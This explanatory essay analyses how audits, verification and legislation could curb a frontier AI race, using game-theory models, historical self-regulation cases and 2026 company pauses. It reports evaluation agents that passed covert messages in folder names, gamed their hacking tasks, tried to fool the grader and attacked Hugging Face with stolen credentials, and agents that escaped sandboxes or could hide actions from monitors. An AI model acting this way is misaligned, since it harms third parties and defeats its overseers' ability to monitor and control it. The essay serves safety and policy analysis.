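# Independent audits, verification technology and legislation as safeguards against a race to build frontier AI

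## What is the race to build frontier AI, and what safeguards are proposed against it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. Only a handful of companies build it, including the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay from September 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress and that China's developers trail far behind. The American and Chinese governments both care who leads. When American executives suggested a slowdown that month, President Trump replied, in Alberto's account, that "whoever wins AI wins".

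Compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, is the scarce input for building frontier AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models, and this importance helps explain why the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a company or state would choose if its rivals were not doing the same. A company that moves quickly because it thinks speed is right is not racing in this sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the likely harms. A race leaves less time, money and staff for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). It also makes the United States and China less likely to cooperate on safety, and it encourages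 secrecy, so the public hears less about the risks.

### Why nobody slows down alone

Anthropic has explained its reason for building frontier AI most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that declining to build the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also says American companies should not slow down by themselves while Chinese ones remain free to advance. OpenAI's position is less explicit, but can be inferred from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which the company predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of its own. If that is right, restraint by OpenAI alone would gain little time. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper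 that Alberto quotes, treated Amodei's call for a slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance.

The company leaders calling for a slowdown also have a commercial interest in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that xAI, whose owner Elon Musk endorsed the call, had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development.

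Anthropic also defends staying in front with an argument it calls the "race to the top". Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices by example. His evidence is an anecdote about hiring, in which recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on that concession, arguing that a company that races in order to set an example gives its rivals a reason to race as well. The hiring anecdote suggests that companies copy practices that help them recruit, but it doesn't show whether they would copy one that delayed them by months.

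Many insiders worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. It is called "full" when no human takes part. Amodei holds that it has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. The outside evidence is weaker. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found good support for the claim that AI is taking over more of AI research, and cited estimates by leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic that full automation could come by 2028. But it noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in capabilities.

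The remedy now under discussion is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the means to do this. IFP found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a conditional rule instead. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that activity into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safe. Capabilities could still grow much faster under this rule than they do today, so a call for "pacing" does not settle how much slowing is enough.

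### A game with two companies

A simple game-theory model shows why companies may still race even if they would all prefer a slower pace. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one gets 80 and the careful one 20. Each company that goes fast adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each company loses 100. So one fast company lowers both expected payoffs by 10, and two fast companies lower them by 20.

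| | Company B is careful | Company B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 10, B: 70 |
| **Company A is fast** | A: 70, B: 10 | A: 30, B: 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 70 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 10 by being careful and 30 by going fast. Either way, A gets 20 more by going fast, and the same holds for B. So both go fast and get 30 each, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both were careful.

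The 20 has two parts. By going fast, a company wins 30 more of the prize but loses 10 to added risk. Its rival also loses 10 to added risk, which the fast company ignores. In this example, the contest for the prize causes most of the harm. Even if each company counted the rival's 10 as its own loss, it would still gain 30 − 20 = 10 by going fast. If the two always split the prize equally, going fast would only add risk, and neither would choose it.

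Now add a rule against going fast, with a penalty F for breaking it and a probability q that someone detects the breach. The expected penalty is q × F, and care becomes the better choice once

q × F > 20.

To deter a company, the chance of detection must exceed 40% if the fine is 50, or 10% if the fine is 200. A fine of 20 or less never deters, even if detection is certain. False accusations against careful companies weaken the deterrent. If they occur with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f) × F > 20, where q is the chance of detection and F is the fine. With a fine of 50, a 10% rate of false accusations raises the required detection rate from 40% to 50%.

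### The safeguards in the terms of the game

Most proposed safeguards act on q or F. The basic tool for raising q is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies run their own evaluations, so outsiders have to trust the results. In an independent audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. The equivalent between states is verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. IFP wants CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing and setting standards for AI models, to help lead the development of verification tools.

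Enforcement is mainly a matter for law. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose customers or staff, but no one can fine it. In the United States, people also disagree about whether state or federal law should apply, because Congress can pass a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter, which is called federal preemption. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a narrow version that would leave states free to legislate on child safety and consumer protection.

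Before anyone can usefully detect or punish "going fast", someone has to define it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A rule can also limit speed directly. A waiting period, for example, is a set time during which a company may not use a new frontier model to develop its successors, except for safety work.

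Researchers included the chance of detection in race models well before the present debate. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams that skip safety precautions may be found out, in which case nobody uses their product and they earn nothing for that round. If the same penalty applied in the game above, a fast company that was caught would lose its 80 against a careful rival or its 50 against a fast one. To deter it, the probability of detection would have to exceed 25% in the first case and 40% in the second.

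### What the game leaves out

The disaster in the game hurts only the two companies, but a real one would also hurt everyone else, and the companies have even less reason to take that harm into account. The size of the prize also matters. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, with the same split, a company would gain an extra 290 by moving fast, and a fine of 50 would be too small to deter it.

The incentive also depends on how dangerous speed is. Had each fast company added more than 30 points of risk instead of 10, care would have been the better choice even without a fine. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a more detailed version of this result. When players must be always safe or always unsafe, the only stable outcome is that everyone is unsafe if the maximum disaster risk is below about 51%, and that everyone is safe if it is above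 about 92%. Between those levels, both outcomes are stable, and each player does best by matching the other. A company in that range would choose care if it were confident that its rival had done so, so verification might work there with little or no penalty. However, companies disagree about how large the risk is, and therefore about which of these situations they are in.

The game also treats speed and carelessness as one choice. The economist Li Gan separates them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, and a common limit on research compute would extend it to 69 months. In the baseline, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to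 spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers that to about 54%, while coordinating their speed lowers it to about 4%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed pace. The qualitative point is more reliable. Auditing safety effort without limiting speed does not change the reward for arriving first. Gan makes this criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits but sets no speed limit or penalties.

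### More rivals, and what they know of each other

This literature usually starts from the formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also have some degree of enmity e. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

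If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that value exceeds 1. More teams (n) or more enmity between them (e) lowers s. A larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety gives less of an advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability, and the case where everyone knows everyone's. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

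| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

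Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress can make the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and μ is small, but total ignorance is never worse than either. This is a limited argument against transparency, since each team in the model chooses only once and has no agreement to keep. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose over time how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues also grant in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. The two results are compatible if the effect of transparency depends on what companies learn. News that a rival is a month behind may speed a company up, while proof that the rival is keeping to an agreed limit may let it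 slow down. An auditor who wants only the second effect should report on compliance without disclosing progress.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, the disaster in such models was largely hypothetical. In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill, on several AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never meant to release. In each task, an agent (a running copy of a model that can operate a computer) had to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

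The agents had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages there, encoded in folder names. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, later reconstructed the exchange. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

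Within hours the agents had a way to generate flags without solving anything. But they inferred from a published paper on ExploitGym that the grading program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. They turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, hoping to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset-server workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because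 OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had obtained the flag.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, responders traced odd network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After agents took over and overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before the new message board appeared.

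The outside investigators took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days in total on its premises. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removal. They looked mainly at 7–13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. There is therefore independent support for the account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's word for how its staff handled the warnings. Neither investigation set out to establish whether competition made the company hasty. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's later case for deeper outside inquiries.

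The damage was small, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The incident still influenced the debate because no person had directed the attack and the agents had cooperated across separate tests to carry it out. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and spoke of pacing capabilities when necessary. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it might be the last such warning. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this forecast. He also urged every frontier company to behave as if the incident had been its own, since Anthropic and others had seen milder ones.

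### Amodei's three-step plan

The plan that Amodei published in September 2026 combines most of these safeguards. He allows that the steps need not come strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier company hosts a team of embedded evaluators from an outside body such as METR. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and most of the access that the company's own risk staff have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. In the game, this step raises q and leaves F unchanged. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might well have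 seen the same alert as the on-call staff and reported it, but the first step would not have given that person the power to stop the run.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern about this inside the companies. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support, and in November he outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Karpf objects to the industry's role. He agrees that a commercial race is a recipe for the worst outcomes, and for that reason he does not want the companies in that race to police themselves.

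In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement might come later. Meanwhile, he wants tighter controls on chips, and he argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. China would therefore have to accept limits while the United States tried to extend its lead. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

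## Why act before a crisis rather than after one?

Each step of Amodei's plan asks companies or governments to bear a cost now to avoid a disaster that has not yet happened. The argument for doing so usually has four premises:

1. The worst harms from frontier AI may be irreversible, so society cannot count on learning from them.
2. Legislatures move more slowly than AI does, so a law that begins with one disaster may arrive after the next.
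3. Laws that legislators write in the wake of a disaster tend to be hasty or badly aimed.
4. Companies that act early can shape workable rules and keep the public's trust.

People use these premises to argue both that governments should legislate early and that companies should act early themselves, and they often conflate the two conclusions. The risk of irreversible harm and the slowness of legislatures are reasons for both. But the poor quality of laws written after disasters is a reason only for early legislation, and the benefits of early company action don't determine when governments should legislate. The two can even conflict, because a company that restrains itself may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary.

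### Slow law and fast technology

The premise about irreversible harm rests on forecasts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 because he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident suggests a more hopeful possibility, that small failures will come first and people will learn from them what to fix. That order isn't guaranteed, though, and a society that waits for an accident before acting cannot control how much harm the accident does.

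In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI was advancing faster than Congress could legislate. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He worried that even the measures policymakers were then starting to consider were at least a year behind the technology.

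In the same essay, Amodei accepts much of the case for waiting. In 2023 and 2024, he says, Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators would later have evidence to use. He thinks that evidence now exists, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company says has found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

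In 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei and Altman did not sign. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to train inspectors or develop ways of checking an agreement, neither of which required a dangerous model.

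These concessions make his position narrower than "act before a crisis". He wants legislators to act once evidence shows what kind of danger they face, but before the worst harm occurs. He would still hold back the much stricter rules that might suit AI as dangerous as nuclear material.

Some people outside the companies would move sooner or go further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the United States could take alone without losing its lead over China. The Indian Express opinion column *iMessage from Claude Mythos* complains that AI companies have made regulation a last resort for redress instead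 of the first line of defence. Millennium Post's *AI Beyond Regulatory Reach?* points to aviation, medicines and banking, where products or firms that cross a threshold automatically face public oversight.

Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees' letter of July 2026 did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who doubts that a crisis is near could still support building the tools for a slowdown, just as a town buys a fire engine before it has a fire.

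The separate claim that companies should act early rests partly on how slowly laws are made. Amodei says, in a passage that The Indian Express quotes, that companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route". In November he described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing. He also argues from Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, where it found that a rigid list of requirements could lead staff to spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that turned out to matter very little. A company can fix this in its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute. This favours letting companies experiment first, which counts somewhat against early legislation.

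### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against drastic early rules in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI may matter as much as electricity did. But Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the effects will take decades, because so much has to go right before a new capability is used across the economy. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent scholarship, safety statutes passed now would aim at the wrong targets, much as planners at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for industrialization in general but could not have foreseen the particular machines.

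Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means strengthening whatever AI might help someone attack, such as the software that runs hospitals. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that controlling who may have a powerful model is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They add that policymakers who neglect resilience now will later have to take more onerous and less effective measures. That is also an argument for acting before a crisis, so their dispute with Amodei is mostly about which early measures to take.

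Slow adoption of AI across the economy does not mean that harm will be slow. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that an attacker need not wait for organisations to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about misuse instead depends on the claim that defenders can keep up with attackers if society prepares. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Its writer still thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

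Some early proposals for AI rules already rest on guesses. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, describes proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them. These bills concern consumer products, so they are weak evidence about rules for frontier models, but Frazier's remedy would apply to both. He wants laws to fund data collection on their own effects and to include sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A wrong guess would then stay in force for a few years instead of indefinitely.

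The Trump administration has other reasons for caution. The president fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, and the White House Accord leaves companies to police themselves. In his June essay, Amodei accepts a standard argument for self-regulation, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs well. The administration has not kept government out entirely, and Amodei also thanks it for an executive order that moved towards a larger federal role.

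Other critics want more legislation, so they distrust early action by companies. Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* calls the industry's talk of self-restraint little more than "performative virtue signalling". A more serious charge is that voluntary measures reduce the pressure for binding ones. Anthropic's record does not fit this charge well, since the company supported transparency laws in California and New York, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad federal preemption. A company trying to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to take either position, although it might still want to help draft the rules.

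### Recombinant DNA, 1975

Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, including more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued similar guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants, as the gene-therapy researcher Martin Cline did in 1981.

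Congress debated several bills on the subject and passed none. Meanwhile, experience suggested that the original fears were overstated, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978. No known outbreak has come from the research. Homeland Security News Wire credits the meeting with helping to keep research from outpacing knowledge of its risks. Nobody can show that it prevented a disaster, since the experiments may never have been dangerous enough to cause one.

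Critics of early rules were partly right about this case, because the first guidelines rested on guesses and were too strict. But the mistake was easy to correct, since an agency could loosen the guidelines without an act of Congress. Conditions were also unusually favourable for early rules, because the biotechnology industry barely existed and one funder had leverage over a large share of the field. Frontier AI companies compete commercially and have no such funder.

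### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data and never approved the drug. Her power to do so came from a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

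Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices. His bill was in trouble until July 1962, when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. President Kennedy signed a new law that October. It required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Under the old law, a drug could go on sale if the agency failed to object in time. The new law also tightened the rules for experimental drugs, which mattered because the American company had given thalidomide samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

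Thalidomide was unsafe, but the most important addition in the law it prompted was a test of effectiveness, so the remedy did not closely match the disaster. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little gain in their quality, though other economists disputed how much of the fall it had caused. Yet the basic test of effectiveness still applies to American medicines, and the FDA used it to remove many useless drugs from the market. Congress had the votes because of the crisis, but it could move quickly because Kefauver's staff had spent years on the subject and most of the preparation was already done.

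### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's.

INPO's strength came partly from the government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The paper cites the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

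Emergency shutdowns did become much rarer in the following years. This was not all due to INPO, because the NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident. The companies also had little reason to race, because there were few of them and regulation limited competition. An accident at any plant threatened them all, so each had a strong interest in the others' safety. Frontier AI companies share some of that interest, as the reaction to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed, but they would lose far more by falling behind a rival.

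### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry was already falling, and it dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 member companies had to adopt. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

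The codes told companies what kinds of programmes to run but let them decide what results to aim for. A member had to reduce its waste, for example, but chose its own target. Members also assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet them.

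King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with chemical companies that had not joined. They predicted each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with its actual emissions. In 1990 members polluted more than similar companies. Over the next six years they also improved more slowly relative to others in their branch. That difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so the data do not firmly show that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but they show no sign that it sped it up.

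The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period. After 1990, companies outside the programme improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies that had stayed out. Another possible explanation they give is that members reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

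*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how poor performers may join a scheme to hide among good ones (adverse selection) and how members may sign up but skip the work (moral hazard). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective schemes tend to have an outside threat behind them and impartial checks on whether members comply. The chemical association later began to require outside certification.

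Bhopal also led Congress to pass a law in 1986 requiring plants to disclose their releases of certain toxic chemicals. King and Lenox took their emissions data from those disclosures. Without that law, they could not have tested the industry's voluntary promise in this way.

### When self-regulation forestalls law

Nash observes, in a volume from the US National Academies, that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government distrusts. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, some people argue that Responsible Care began as an attempt to prevent an "avalanche of regulation". John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled that motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000).

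In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise a political campaign. If they do, both sides lobby, and the result determines how strict the law will be. Companies can avoid this by cleaning up just enough at the start that a campaign would not be worth its cost to citizens.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a law would be worth 100 to the public, and winning it would cost 30 in time and money. The public would gain 70 from a campaign, so voluntary measures worth 70 to the public are enough to prevent one. If those measures cost the companies 40, while the law and the lobbying would cost them 70, the companies will adopt them and save 30. The public is then as well off as if it had campaigned.

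If organising becomes cheaper, perhaps because a disaster has angered people, the companies have to offer more. If a campaign costs 10, they must provide measures worth 90. If it costs more than 100, they face no threat and need not offer anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in data on American toxic emissions, which fell more where conservation groups had more members.

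The good result depends on the public knowing what the measures are worth. If measures that appear to be worth 70 are really worth 20, people don't campaign and end up 50 worse off than if they had. This seems to have happened with Responsible Care. King and Lenox point out that the industry was protecting its reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing what people think as well as by reducing pollution. An AI company's safety promises are at least as hard for outsiders to judge.

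The promise also has to last, because a company could make it while public concern is high and drop it once the campaign has faded. In early 2026 Anthropic reworked a commitment not to build more powerful systems without specified safety conditions, and Millennium Post reports that its leaders cited competitive pressure and the absence of binding regulation. Even a kept promise can leave some people worse off, because the citizens who decide whether to campaign may not be the ones who bear the risk. An AI disaster could hurt people in countries that have no say over American law.

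### Which premises survive

None of the four cases tests the premise about irreversible harm. Thalidomide and Bhopal permanently harmed their victims, but societies could still learn from these disasters and write new rules. An argument that an AI disaster would be different has to rest on the properties of AI.

The cases partly support the premise that legislatures are slow. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, where no disaster occurred, but it acted on the thalidomide story in less than three months. If people can recover from the first serious AI disaster, legislators may respond faster than Amodei fears.

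Laws written after a disaster can be good ones. The drug law of 1938 kept thalidomide off the American market, and the disclosure law of 1986 produced data that researchers and the public could use. The 1962 drug law was less closely matched to the crisis that prompted it, but it has lasted for more than sixty years. Its history supports drafting legislation and gathering evidence in advance, even if the legislation passes only after something goes wrong.

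Early or voluntary action by an industry worked best when someone outside it could punish a breach, as the detection and penalty terms in the two-company game would predict. The NIH could withdraw grants and the NRC could close reactors, but Responsible Care had no comparable enforcer in the years King and Lenox studied.

Of the four cases, only Asilomar came before any disaster, and in none did a legislature pass a law before one, so they offer little direct evidence on whether governments should legislate early. Four well-known cases also could not settle a general rule. A fair test would include technologies that governments regulated early for no good reason, and voluntary schemes that failed too quietly for anyone to study.

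## Can companies slow down by themselves, alone or together?

In the two-company game, neither company goes slowly unless someone can penalise it for going fast. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on new models in the second half of 2026 without any law requiring it. The table lists each measure and its status as of the latest report.

| Measure | What the company stopped | How long | Latest known state |
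|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for one large run | Ended |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | No end date | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic, next Claude model | Start of the first training stage | At least six weeks, from November to January | In force on 3 December |
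| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to develop better ones | 14 days for each such model | In force as an experiment |

### OpenAI's pauses

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security*. OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The suspension lasted two weeks and applied to training that prepared models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

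In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models altogether. It used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its sealed research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had set up wrongly. The company fixed the problems they found and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

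Even an 11-day pause gave OpenAI time to make real repairs, but outsiders had little chance to check them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

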